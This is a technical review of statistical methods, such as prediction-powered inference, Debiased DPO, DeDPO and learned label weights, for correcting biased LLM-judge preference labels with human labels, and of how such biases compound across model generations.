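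Pairs with both labels show whether the judge and people tend to choose the longer answer on the same questions. If they do, much of the chance variation in the human sample cancels out. Without the extra labelling, the developer could compare the judge's 70% on its own pairs with people's 50% on theirs. But subtracting that difference from 70% just returns the human figure, so the AI labels add nothing to the estimate.

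The variance of the corrected estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

Var(AI)/N + Var(AI − human)/n

The AI term is tiny here because N is large. The other term depends on how often the judge and people disagree. The difference between their labels is 0 when they agree and 1 or −1 when they don't, so its variance is the disagreement rate minus the square of the average difference. If they agree on 76% of pairs, the variance is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20. If their labels are independent, they agree on 50% of pairs, and the variance is 0.46. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same variance from the judge's two error rates. With 76% agreement, this judge picks the shorter answer in 4% of the pairs where people chose the longer one, and the longer answer in 44% of the pairs where people chose the shorter one.

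| Method | Estimated rate for the longer answer | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all 10,000 labels | 68% | 0.005 |
| Use the 1,000 human labels alone | 50% | 0.016 |
| Correct the AI labels, 76% agreement | 50% | 0.015 |
| Correct the AI labels, independent of human labels | 50% | 0.022 |

Correction removes the bias in both cases, but it improves on the human labels alone only when agreement exceeds about 73%. Even at 76%, the corrected estimate is only as precise as one from about 1,120 human labels, so the judge's 10,000 labels add as much precision as about 120 more human labels would. At the prices Lambert estimates, the 10,000 judge labels and the 120 human labels would cost roughly the same.

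Agreement is also an unreliable measure of what a judge can contribute. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that a judge who agrees with the true labels at rate r can still have a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. In one test, they graded Claude Sonnet and artificially improved versions of it against GPT-4's exam answers, 84% of which were correct. The ranking was badly distorted because a model lost points whenever it answered correctly and GPT-4 did not.

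They also show that the possible reduction in human labels depends on the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. Agreement can be high even when there is no correlation, for example when a judge labels everything safe and nearly everything is safe. Using human labels to correct a judge whose labels never vary gives exactly the same precision as using the human labels alone.

Their main theorem is that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best double the effective number of human labels, however many AI labels it supplies. In their experiments, they found larger savings in human labels only when the strongest models judged much weaker ones. Developers training a new model to surpass existing ones often have only judges that are no more accurate than the new model.

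### How much to rely on the judge

The developer doesn't have to apply the full correction. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a setting λ that controls how much the AI labels contribute:

human average + λ × (AI average on N pairs − AI average on n pairs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the two kinds of label vary together, which the developer estimates from the pairs that have both. In the example with 76% agreement, the best λ is about 0.56, which lowers the standard error to 0.013 and makes the judge's labels worth about 410 human ones instead of 120. When the labels are independent, the best λ is 0 and the standard error returns to 0.016.

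With enough human labels, this version is never less precise than using them alone. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined what happens with few human labels. The developer has to estimate λ from those same labels, and errors in λ add variance. For normally distributed labels, the method beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.03 with 1,000 human labels and 0.24 with 20. They also found that using all the human labels both to choose λ and to compute the estimate tends to produce confidence intervals that are too narrow. Splitting the labels in two avoids this but raises the correlation required.

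A reward model trained with 1,000 human labels may have only 20 on some subject, such as tax questions in Norwegian. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) adds that prediction quality usually varies across a dataset, so including more predictions can make an estimate worse even when many of them are good.

Pooling can be reasonable when a judge's bias is very small, because a slightly biased estimate with low variance can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one with high variance. In the example, pooling would have a lower average squared error than the human labels alone if the judge's bias were below about 1.7 points. But the developer would have to know that the bias was this small, and an estimate of it from 1,000 pairs labelled by both sources, with 76% agreement, has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Mani and colleagues describe a similar result from earlier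 research, which found that methods that use the data to decide how much weight to give a biased estimate do poorly when the bias is around 1/√n, or about 3 points here.

Precision also depends on what the developer stores. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping an LLM's full probabilities, rather than only its top choice, can materially change how efficient the correction is. Suppose the judge in the independent case gives the longer answer a 70% probability on every pair, and the software draws each label at random with that probability. The standard error is 0.022 with the drawn labels and 0.016 with the probabilities, because random drawing adds noise unrelated to the answers.

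### When one correction is not enough

The example has a single bias of 20 points. Suppose instead that the judge favours longer answers by 40 points in casual conversation, has no length bias on code, and sees equal numbers of both. The average bias is still 20 points. If the developer subtracts 20 everywhere, the corrected rate of choosing the longer answer is 70% for conversation and 30% for code, although people chose it half the time in both. The reward model would learn to favour longer answers in conversation and shorter ones in code.

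Mozer derives the general result for experiments that compare two groups. With one shared correction, the error in the estimated difference between the groups equals the difference between the judge's biases in them. Here that error is 40 points, and collecting more human labels does not reduce it. Calculating a separate correction for each group fixes the problem, but this requires a record of which group each pair belongs to and enough pairs in each group with both human and judge labels. Mozer also recommends following an old rule and collecting more human labels where the judge's errors vary most.

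A developer may not know which groups matter. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) studied LLMs that label online conversations and found that their errors varied with the structure of the conversation, which made it look as if addressing someone as "you" led to escalation. Agreement with human labels did not reveal the problem, and adjusting for the labeller's measured error rates did not correct it. The paper recommends choosing the validation sample according to the pattern under study. For preference labels, for instance, this would mean checking the judge separately on long and short answers before drawing conclusions about length.

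The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error on the pairs with both labels as on the rest. Mozer warns that providers often update their models without notice. If one version of a judge labelled the 1,000 pairs with both labels and a later version labelled the other 9,000, the developer could mistakenly subtract the old version's bias from the new version's labels.

The judge also should not have learned from the human labels that the developer uses to correct it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions only reduce precision, but that the method is valid only if the predictions are made independently of the data used for inference. A judge that has been given the human labels will look more accurate on those pairs than on new ones, so the developer will underestimate its bias. This could happen in a pipeline like that of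 Liu and colleagues, which shows its judges similar human-labelled pairs before each decision. Developers can avoid this by keeping some human labels out of the judge's prompts and training data, if they have recorded which ones it was given.

### Debiased DPO

Correcting a rate is only an illustration, because developers want a trained policy. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* applies the same subtraction to the training loss. Its main method, Debiased DPO or DB-DPO, works as follows:

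1. The judge labels N pairs, and the software computes the ordinary DPO loss on them.
2. The judge also labels the n pairs that people have labelled.
3. For each of those n pairs, the software computes the loss once with the AI label and once with the human label, and takes the difference.
4. It averages the differences, with a weight w for each pair, and subtracts the result from the loss in step 1.

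In the length example, let g be the reward gap in favour of the longer answer. The average loss on AI labels is log(1 + e^g) − 0.7g. Replacing a label for the longer answer with one for the shorter answer raises the loss by g, so correcting the 20-point difference adds 0.2g to the average. The corrected loss is log(1 + e^g) − 0.5g, which is lowest at g = 0. Training on this loss recovers the human preference without anyone identifying length as the cause of the bias.

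When the person and the judge disagree on a pair, the subtraction lets the correction fall without limit as the policy widens the gap in favour of the person's choice. A large model that memorises individual pairs could reduce the loss this way without learning anything general. The paper's theory assumes bounded rewards, which rules out an unlimited fall.

The weight w deals with responses from different generators. Developers often take human labels from an existing dataset, whose answers came from older models, and AI labels on answers from the model they are about to train. The judge's errors on the old answers may be unrepresentative of its errors on the new ones. The paper therefore weights each human-labelled pair by a density ratio:

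w = [P_new(response 1) / P_old(response 1)] × [P_new(response 2) / P_old(response 2)]

P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the newer and older generators would write the response to that prompt. If the newer model is twice as likely to write each of the two responses in a pair, the pair has a weight of 4. If the same model wrote all the responses, every weight is 1. When the older generator's probabilities are unavailable, developers have to estimate the ratio. The experiments do this with a classifier trained to tell the two sets of pairs apart.

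The guarantees also require that both sets have prompts from the same distribution, and that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward that the policy can represent. Any answer the newer model might write must have some chance of appearing in the human-labelled set. If that set has no answers longer than 500 words, for example, no choice of weights lets us estimate the judge's errors on longer ones. The ratios also must not be too extreme, or a handful of pairs will dominate the correction.

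Under these assumptions and some technical conditions on the policy class, the policy's shortfall in reward from the ideal one is, up to a constant factor, at most about

√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in w)

where v measures the complexity of the policy class and ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. More AI labels shrink only the term with N. The term with n shrinks with more human labels or a better judge, and cutting disagreement from 24% to 6% helps as much as quadrupling the number of human labels.

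The experiments covered movie reviews with positive sentiment, Reddit summaries and single-turn dialogue. The team deliberately biased its judges toward the first answer listed, the longer summary or the answer most typical of the judge's own writing. These judges agreed with the reference labels 63.0%, 63.1% and 67.1% of the time, respectively. By default, 20% of the training pairs had reference labels. The table compares DPO on the pooled labels, DB-DPO, and DPO with reference labels for every pair. Win rates are against the starting model's text for sentiment and against the dataset's own answers for the other tasks.

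| Task and evaluator | Pooled labels | DB-DPO | All reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, scored by a reward model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summarization, judged by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summarization, judged by GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, judged by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, judged by GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

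DB-DPO beat pooling in every row and closed about 30% to 55% of the gap to full reference labels. The dialogue results are weak evidence, since each figure has a margin of 1.9 points. The margins cover only the choice of test prompts for a single trained policy, so they don't show how much results would vary across training runs.

Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the reference labels for summarization and dialogue, and a reward model supplied them for sentiment, in place of human annotators. The experiments therefore test whether the method can steer a policy from one model's preferences towards another's. The gains on summarization and dialogue were larger when Haiku was also the evaluator, which shows that the correction pulls towards the preferences of the model that supplied the reference labels. The main comparison lacks a policy trained on the 20% of reference labels alone, so it is unclear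 how much the biased labels contributed after correction.

The team also varied the share of reference labels for summarization. Under Haiku, DB-DPO with 10% reference labels won 73.4% of comparisons, more than pooling with 30% (72.5%). Under GPT-6 Luna, pooling was slightly ahead (72.9% to 72.5%). The density ratio made little difference. Setting every w to 1 lowered DB-DPO's win rate under Haiku from 74.6% to 74.0%, which is within the margin of error.

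The paper's second method, DIPO, avoids the Bradley-Terry formula. It uses the judge to estimate how often the policy's answers beat those of a reference model, then subtracts a weighted average of the judge's errors on human-labelled pairs. On summarization, DIPO beat its pooled counterpart under Haiku (69.8% to 65.6%) but not under GPT-6 Luna (67.0% to 67.7%). A variant that adds another term for the reference labels reached 75.8% under Haiku and 72.2% under GPT-6 Luna. That term also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the reference model, which may explain some of the gain.

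### A test with human labels

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a similar correction to train image generators. Its experiments fill some of the gaps in the DB-DPO study because the reference labels came from people and the judge's bias occurred naturally. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL, tended to favour images with a consistent style, while people cared more about photographic realism.

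Their method, DeDPO, has the judge label every pair and then adjusts the label on the pairs that people also saw. The adjusted label is

AI label + (all pairs / human-labelled pairs) × (human label − AI label)

If an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs and people label 1,000 of them, each disagreement between the judge and a person counts ten times. Where the judge chose the longer answer (1) and the person chose the shorter (0), the adjusted label is 1 − 10 = −9. This weight compensates for similar errors on the 9,000 pairs that no person checked. Where the two agree, the label doesn't change.

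In the main experiment, the team took 5,000 pairs of images from each of two datasets, kept the human labels on a random 1,250 and had the judge label the rest. On Pick-a-Pic, where the judge agreed with people 83% of the time, the older of two image models produced these scores on PickScore, a model that predicts human preferences between images:

| Training labels | PickScore |
|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 |
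| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, pooled | 21.71 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected with DeDPO | 21.91 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 |

Pooling was slightly worse than discarding the AI labels in this case, but slightly better with the newer image model and on the other dataset, so pooling biased labels is not always harmful. On the other dataset, the judge's labels matched human labels 93% of the time, and DeDPO's advantage over pooling on PickScore was too small to distinguish from chance.

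About 20 people also compared images from the trained models without knowing which model made which image. Leaving out ties, they preferred DeDPO over pooling in 57.3% of comparisons for visual quality and 54.1% overall. The figure for following the prompt was 53.4%, which was not statistically significant. They preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels over DeDPO in 54.0% of comparisons overall, so the correction did not quite make up for the missing human labels.

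DeDPO does not need a density ratio because the team chose the human-labelled pairs at random from the same pool. If developers send people the pairs that the judge finds difficult, they must know or estimate each pair's chance of selection. Pham and colleagues prove that the resulting error depends on the product of the errors in those estimates and the judge's errors. If the selection probabilities are exactly right, the judge's bias does not carry over into the result, and if the judge is nearly perfect, wrong probabilities have little effect. Developers can record the probabilities when they select the pairs, but may struggle to reconstruct them later.

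The study also tested a model that labelled pairs while learning from the human labels. With this model's labels, the correction raised PickScore only from 21.79 to 21.84, compared with a gain of 0.20 with the external judge's labels. This fits the warning about independence, because a labeller that has fitted the human labels leaves few visible errors to correct.

### Human labels copied from the judge

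All these methods treat the labels marked "human" as the standard. If the annotators are careless or share a bias, the correction reproduces their errors. If some of these labels actually came from the judge, the correction partly compares the judge with itself and misses some of its bias.

Suppose that annotators copied 30% of the 1,000 human labels in the length example from the judge, on pairs chosen at random. The remaining 70% still favour the longer answer half the time. The apparent human rate is

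0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 70% = 56%

The measured difference between the judge and people shrinks from 20 points to 14. Subtracting 14 points from 70% gives 56%, so the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24, instead of 0. This is still much better than pooling, which would now give 68.6%. In general, the remaining bias equals the copied share times the judge's bias, and collecting more labels in the same way does not reduce it.

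The usual checks would make the contaminated data look better. Copied labels always match the judge's, so measured agreement rises from 76% to 83%. The standard error of the corrected estimate falls from 0.015 to 0.013, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 59%, which excludes the true value. Tuning λ does not help. The higher agreement raises the best λ from 0.56 to 0.66, but the estimate stays centred on 56%. In DeDPO, copied labels contribute no correction because they match the judge's.

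This can happen even if no annotator copies the judge outright. The result would be the same if seeing the judge's suggestions moved everyone's choices from 50% to 56%, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that suggestions can shift labels in that direction.

With an accurate record of how each label was made, the developer could drop the 300 copied labels and correct the judge with the other 700. The estimate would return to 50%, with a standard error of 0.018 instead of 0.015. If annotators had copied mostly on difficult pairs, the remaining 700 would no longer be a random sample, and the developer would also have to adjust for that.

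Without a record, the developer could collect new labels under supervision and compare the rates. They would need about 1,200 labels on new pairs, more than the original dataset contained, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point shift.

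## Experiments that mix the two sources

Two studies from late 2026 trained models on human data, on AI data and on mixtures of the two. In both, pooling the sources usually gave worse results than using the better source alone. *Human or Synthetic?* concludes that developers should commit to one source. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) found that a mixture can beat either source alone if each label has its own weight in training.

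### What a fixed budget buys

*Human or Synthetic?* compares sets of human and synthetic examples with the same total cost. The human examples came from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3 for helpfulness and OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. For the synthetic examples, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the users' messages or Reddit posts, then two responses to each. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, judged every pair 32 times with the responses in random order, and the majority vote became the label. The two kinds of data therefore differ in their prompts and responses as well as in their labels.

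The study's estimate of $1.30 per human example is based on crowdworker costs in a 2022 project and is probably too low for HelpSteer3, where three to five people judged each pair. A synthetic example cost about 1.0 cent for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarization, nearly all of it for the judge's 32 votes.

The team trained three open base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses in its data, then trained it on the preference labels with DPO. For each of 2,048 test prompts, an LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained model's answer with the preferred response in the test set.

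At these prices, $100 buys 76 human examples or about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness examples. With synthetic data, the models made most of their gains from the first few hundred dollars of data and then levelled off. Olmo's helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Models trained on the human examples in HelpSteer3 performed about as they had before training on budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 human examples, two of the three models beat the best result from synthetic data.

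On summarization, human data did not match synthetic data for any model. Small amounts of human data made Qwen worse. Its win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human examples, and was back to 42% after 6,000. With 12,000 examples, which cost $15,600, it reached 53%, well below its best result with synthetic data.

Even at equal numbers, the synthetic examples seem to have improved these models' summaries more than the human examples did, at least as scored by this judge, so price does not fully explain the advantage of synthetic data. About $200 buys 10,300 synthetic summaries, roughly the number of human examples in the $13,000 set, and the synthetic curves had already flattened by that point.

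The human sources also differed greatly from one another. Models from all three families performed worse after training on SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments, than before it. SHP counts a comment as preferred if it scored higher than an earlier comment on the same post, without anyone being asked to compare the two. Reddit scores also reflect humour and visibility. Restricting the topics and keeping only pairs with a large difference in score did not solve the problem. A developer who gave extra weight to all labels marked "human" would also give extra weight to SHP.

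### Mixtures at $13,000

A mixture can be mostly synthetic even when most of the budget goes to human data, because a human helpfulness example costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one. If 90% of the budget goes to human data, the developer spends nine times as much on human examples as on synthetic ones, but still gets about 14 synthetic examples for each human one (130/9). The table shows what $13,000 buys at different splits.

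| Human share of budget | Human examples | Synthetic examples, helpfulness | Synthetic examples, summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 127,500 | 67,000 |
| 95% | 9,500 | 63,700 | 33,500 |
| 98% | 9,800 | 25,500 | 13,400 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 12,700 | 6,700 |

The team trained on mixtures with human shares from 95% to 99%. For nearly every model and task, the average win rate was lower than with the better source alone, and sometimes lower than with either source alone. Qwen came closest to an exception on helpfulness, where the better of its two training runs slightly beat the best result with human data at two of the mixtures, but the average of the runs did not.

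The clearest failure was Llama on summarization. It won 59% of comparisons with human data alone and 72% with the best synthetic set, but only 52% to 56% with the mixtures. A shortage of human data can't explain this, since the 95% mixture had only 500 fewer human examples than the pure human set. Bias in the AI labels isn't an obvious explanation either, because synthetic data alone did better than human data alone.

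*Human or Synthetic?* suggests that mixing may dilute the better source. Dilution would explain a result between those of the two pure sources, but not one below both. Another possible explanation is that models trained on the mixture left too much out of their summaries, which averaged only 37 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 213 after training on human data alone and 92 after synthetic data alone.

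The comparison is slightly unfair to the mixtures, because the study measures them against the best of five synthetic budgets, chosen after the results were known. That could matter where the difference is small, but it can hardly explain Llama's gap of 16 points or more. The study also tested only plain pooling, so it doesn't show whether weighting would have helped.

### Learning a weight for each label

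Driss and colleagues began with 155,577 preference labels from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. They had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, judge the same pairs of answers, and it agreed with the users 68% of the time. They then built the mixture from 45,000 pairs with the users' labels and a different 110,000 pairs with Gemini's. At that rate of agreement, Gemini's label differed from the user's on about 35,000 of its pairs. The users were presumably wrong in some of these cases, since each of their labels came from a single vote.

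Their method weights the reward-model loss label by label instead of source by source. To find the weights, it uses a target set, a small collection of preference labels that the developers trust. For the mixture, this was 3,000 labels from Arena users on prompts that call for expert knowledge. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set every weight to 1 and start with an untrained reward model.
2. Train the reward model on the weighted labels for one segment, typically 5% to 10% of a full training run.
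3. Measure the reward model's loss on the target set.
4. For every training label, calculate how the target loss would have changed if that label had counted slightly more during the segment. This quantity is the *metagradient*.
5. Lower the weight of labels that raised the target loss and increase the weight of those that reduced it. Set any negative weight to zero.
6. Continue with the next segment, using the new weights. At the end of the run, reset the reward model, keep the weights and start again.

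After several runs, the weights are fixed and can be used to train a final model. The target labels affect the reward model only through these weights.

In the length example, people choose the longer answer half the time and the judge chooses it 70% of the time, so 68% of the 10,000 pooled labels favour the longer answer. If the target set consists of human labels, giving more weight to labels that favour the longer answer would raise the loss on that set, so the algorithm lowers their weight and raises the weight of the others.

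Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive the weights that would remove the bias completely. If a share q of the labels favours the longer answer, and labels for the longer and shorter answers have weights w_long and w_short, the model learns a gap of

ln(q / (1 − q)) + ln(w_long / w_short)

When q is 68%, the gap is zero if each label for the longer answer counts 0.47 times as much as a label for the shorter one. Unlike a single weight for each source, this weighting removes the bias without dropping any of the 10,000 labels. However, it also reduces the weight of the 500 human labels for the longer answer, because training does not distinguish them from AI labels for the longer answer.

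Weighting can make a wrong label count for less but cannot reverse it. Driss and colleagues study a simplified case in which a labeller is right on half of the inputs and slightly wrong on the rest. They prove that choosing the best subset of the labels removes the error as the dataset grows, while training on all the labels and then fine-tuning on a small trusted set leaves some error however much data there is. The proof assumes that the method finds the best subset, which the practical algorithm may not do, and that there are enough correct labels to choose from.

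Driss and colleagues found that looking only one training step ahead when updating the weights, as several earlier methods did, made the results much worse. Longer segments take more computation, however. On 77,000 labels, the method needed about 58 GPU-hours, even though the reward model had only half a billion parameters. No method in the comparison that used less computation matched its result.

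### Results with Gemini and bot labels

Without weights, the reward model trained on 45,000 human labels predicted held-out expert preferences best. Gemini's 110,000 labels gave poor results on their own, and combining them with the human labels gave better results, but no better than the human labels alone. With learned weights, the mixture gave the best result, and the results from Gemini's labels alone were much closer to those from human labels. The held-out set had only 547 pairs, so small differences could be due to chance.

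The team also added 10,000 labels that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users to sets of between 10,000 and 100,000 ordinary ones. Without weights, the flagged labels could make the reward model worse, particularly when they were a large share of the total. Learned weights offset the damage in almost every case. The algorithm had no access to Arena's flags, but the weights of the flagged labels gradually fell during training.

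The largest reported gain came in a test that changed the subject of the target set to science, mathematics and coding. Its 6,796 pairs had labels from qualified annotators or from checks of mathematical correctness. Training on all the Arena users' labels with equal weights gave the reward model a loss of 0.663 on new pairs of this kind, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557, which raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct label from about 52% to 57%. Some of this gain must come from giving more weight to labels on relevant subjects, so it doesn't measure how well the method handles unreliable labels.

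The target set can be small. When the team had a fixed number of trusted science and coding labels, it did best by keeping 250 of them as the target and adding the rest to the training data. But there are far more weights than target labels, so the weights can overfit. The first few updates with expert prompts as the target sometimes improved results on new pairs before later ones made them worse. The team used another 100 trusted labels to decide when to stop.

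Weights learned on a small model also worked better than equal weights on three larger ones. The team learned them with a half-billion-parameter model on 45,000 Arena labels and 5,000 science and coding labels, then used them unchanged to train reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

In another version, the team learned a rule that calculates each label's weight from the text of the prompt and the two responses. The rule has 4,609 adjustable numbers regardless of the dataset's size, and it can assign weights to labels that arrive later. When the team applied the rule to the full set of Arena labels, most of which had not been used to learn it, all three larger models again improved. These tests did not include Gemini's labels.

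### Why the studies favour different sources

The two studies' results on mixtures are compatible, since neither found that plain pooling beat the better source. The proportions were also similar, with 2.4 AI labels per human label in Driss and colleagues' study and 2.6 synthetic examples per human example in the 98% helpfulness mixture in *Human or Synthetic?*. Their results differ more on which source is better on its own.

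| | *Human or Synthetic?* | Driss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI supplied | Prompts, responses and labels | Labels only |
| Models trained | Chatbots | Reward models |
| Test of the mixture | An LLM judge compares answers | Prediction of new human labels |
| Better source alone | Synthetic for summaries, mixed results for helpfulness | Human |
| Pooling without weights | Usually worse than the better source | No better than human labels alone |

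Each test probably gave the winning source some advantage. In the Gemini experiment, Arena users supplied both the human training labels and the expert test labels. In *Human or Synthetic?*, the test prompts for helpfulness came from Anthropic's dialogue data, which the team had also used as the model for the length and format of its synthetic conversations. An LLM judge then decided each comparison. Two of the paper's authors checked 50 comparisons per task and agreed with the judge about as often as with each other, but on summaries they agreed with each other only 60% of the time.

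The responses are another likely reason. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* changed only the labels, which came from a probe trained on 500 of the original ones. With DPO, a model trained on original labels overtook the one trained on probe labels at somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels. In the fixed-budget study, where the prompts and responses also changed, 769 HelpSteer3 examples made little difference, and even 10,000 were not always enough to overtake the synthetic data. These experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that part of the advantage of synthetic data came from the responses that the models learned to imitate.

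Pooling can help when human labels are scarce. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, started with 1,000 human-labelled pairs from the same Anthropic data and expanded the set to eight times its size with new responses. Reward models trained on the data then picked the best of 16 answers, and a separate reward model scored the picks. The score rose from 1.49 to 1.93 when a well-trained reward model had labelled the new pairs, but fell to 1.32 when the labels came from the probability that a language model gave to each response. Both mixtures added the same amount of data, so label quality seems to have determined whether pooling helped. But reward models both supplied the successful labels and scored the results, so the gain may partly reflect traits those models share.

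Tao and colleagues got their best score, 2.20, by making small random changes to the numerical representations of responses that people had already compared and keeping the original labels. These labels don't fit either "human" or "AI", because a person compared the original responses but never saw the altered pair.

Adding AI labels can reduce performance. Pham and colleagues trained image generators on a fixed set of 1,250 human labels plus increasing numbers of AI labels, and performance dropped as the AI share grew. Their correction reduced the drop.

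Developers can also decide which source to use before collecting a label. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues got better labels by training a router that sends each pair to either a person or a language model. Anyone who later corrects for the language model's bias would need a record of how the router assigned pairs.

### Weighting without trusted labels

A target set costs money, and several methods are designed to work without one. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) weights labels according to who gave them. It estimates how often each annotator says "first", "second" or "tie" for each possible right answer. The right answers are unknown, so it estimates them together with the annotators' reliability, using pairs that several people have judged.

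This approach requires an identifier for each annotator, but no trusted labels. An LLM judge could count as one more annotator. However, labels that agree with one another tend to look reliable. If most annotators had consulted the same chatbot, the method would probably give them high weights and treat an independent annotator who disagreed as unreliable.

Qu and colleagues translate each prompt into Chinese and back into English, then look for weights that make the model prefer the same response under both wordings. This requires neither annotator identities nor trusted labels. They tested the method by randomly reversing 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels in two human-labelled datasets. In four of the six tests, it won more comparisons against ordinary DPO than a version with a trusted set did, and it was close behind that version in the other two.

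The weights separated intact labels from reversed ones less clearly as errors became more common. On summaries with 20% of labels reversed, the average weight was 0.72 for intact labels and 0.33 for reversed ones. On dialogue with 40% reversed, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished the two groups.

Randomly reversed labels are also easier to handle than labels from a biased judge. A model that has learned to prefer longer answers will usually prefer the same answer after the prompt is translated into another language and back, so this check would give little reason to reduce the weight of the labels that caused the bias.

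Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, address label errors that are more common on some examples than on others. They point out that these error rates generally can't be estimated from the unreliable labels alone, so they set aside 5% of the data with trusted labels to estimate the chance of error for each example. They then correct the loss instead of only weighting it. For instance, if 20% of labels are wrong in each direction, the method multiplies the loss for the recorded label by 1.33 and subtracts 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label.

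CleanRM worked better than all 20 alternatives in tests with simulated errors and ratings of single responses. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the reward model accounted for 65% of the variation in the correct labels without any correction, 77% with the best method that used no trusted labels, and 80% with CleanRM. Trusted labels were not enough by themselves, since Meta-Weight-Net, an early method that learns weights from a trusted set, reached only 72%.

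*DORM*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, combines the two approaches for reward models. It bases the initial weights on the model's uncertainty and on disagreement between predictions, then adjusts them to improve performance on a validation set. That set has the same role as the target set of Driss and colleagues, so its labels need to be just as trustworthy.

### Whether learned weights replace a source tag

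The algorithm of Driss and colleagues never uses the source of a label. It calculates a new label's weight from the text, so a pair with a given choice gets the same weight whether a person or Gemini made the choice. In the Gemini experiment, the text would have given no clue to the source, because the team had divided pairs from the same collection at random. Learned weights can therefore do much of what a developer might want from a source tag when training once on a fixed dataset.

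The situation changes when new labels arrive in different proportions. In the length example, the rule learned to count labels for the longer answer 0.47 times, based on a pool that was 10% human. Suppose the next batch is half human, with 5,000 labels from each source. It contains 6,000 labels for the longer answer and 4,000 for the shorter. Applying the old rule gives

(6,000 × 0.47) / (6,000 × 0.47 + 4,000) = 41%

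The correct rate is 50%, so the reward model would now learn to prefer shorter answers. With source tags, the developer could leave the human labels unchanged and give each of the judge's labels for the longer answer 3/7 the weight of a label for the shorter one. This would give 50% for both batches, as long as the judge's bias stayed the same.

Tags also make it possible to check the weights. Driss and colleagues needed Arena's flags to show that bot labels lost weight. If the average weight of one judge's labels fell, a developer could look for a change in the judge, but computing that average requires tags.

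A record of which chatbot wrote each response can also be useful in training. Arena stores this information, and Driss and colleagues used it to learn weights for a reward model that ranks chatbots correctly. Across nine tests on chatbots left out of the target ranking, the median correlation with the ranking from human votes was 0.83 with equal weights and 0.95 with the learned weights. Datasets that don't record the writer of each response can't be used this way.

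The origin of the target set matters most, because the weights pull the reward model towards whatever preferences that set contains. The term "clean" can be misleading, since one of the three datasets that Pan and colleagues treat as clean before adding errors is UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from an AI model. A method that recovers those ratings recovers an AI judge's preferences. Human target labels have a similar problem if annotators copied some of them from the judge, and testing on data collected in the same way would not reveal it.

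## Models and simulations of feedback loops

The mixing experiments each trained a single generation of models. But developers train successive generations, and a model trained on AI labels may later provide the labels for its successor. In that loop, the model labels pairs of responses, a reward model learns from those labels and is used to train the next policy, and that policy labels the next round of pairs. Any bias that survives one round carries over into the next.

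Researchers have studied a related loop more thoroughly, in which models train on text or images that earlier models generated. This can cause *model collapse*, a loss of quality or diversity. Both loops can run at once, since AI labels often compare AI-written responses. Models trained repeatedly on generated text tend to lose rare material, whereas repeated use of AI labels tends to build up the judges' consistent errors.

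### How a small bias grows

The *lean* of a set of labels is how much more often they favour the longer answer than people do, in percentage points. In the length example, the pooled labels favour the longer answer 68% of the time and people favour it 50% of the time, so the lean is 18 points.

Suppose that each new judge inherits the lean of the labels that trained it and adds 2 points, perhaps because it likes its own wordy style. The developer pools its labels with a share h of fresh human labels, which have no lean:

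lean(next) = (1 − h) × (lean + 2)

If the first judge learned from human labels alone and h is 10%, the lean is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points after one round and 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.4 after two. Each round's human labels remove a tenth of a growing total, so each increase is smaller than the last. The lean settles at 2(1 − h)/h.

| Human share h | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
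| 0% | 2.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | None |
| 7% | 1.9 | 8.1 | 13.7 | 20.3 | 26.6 |
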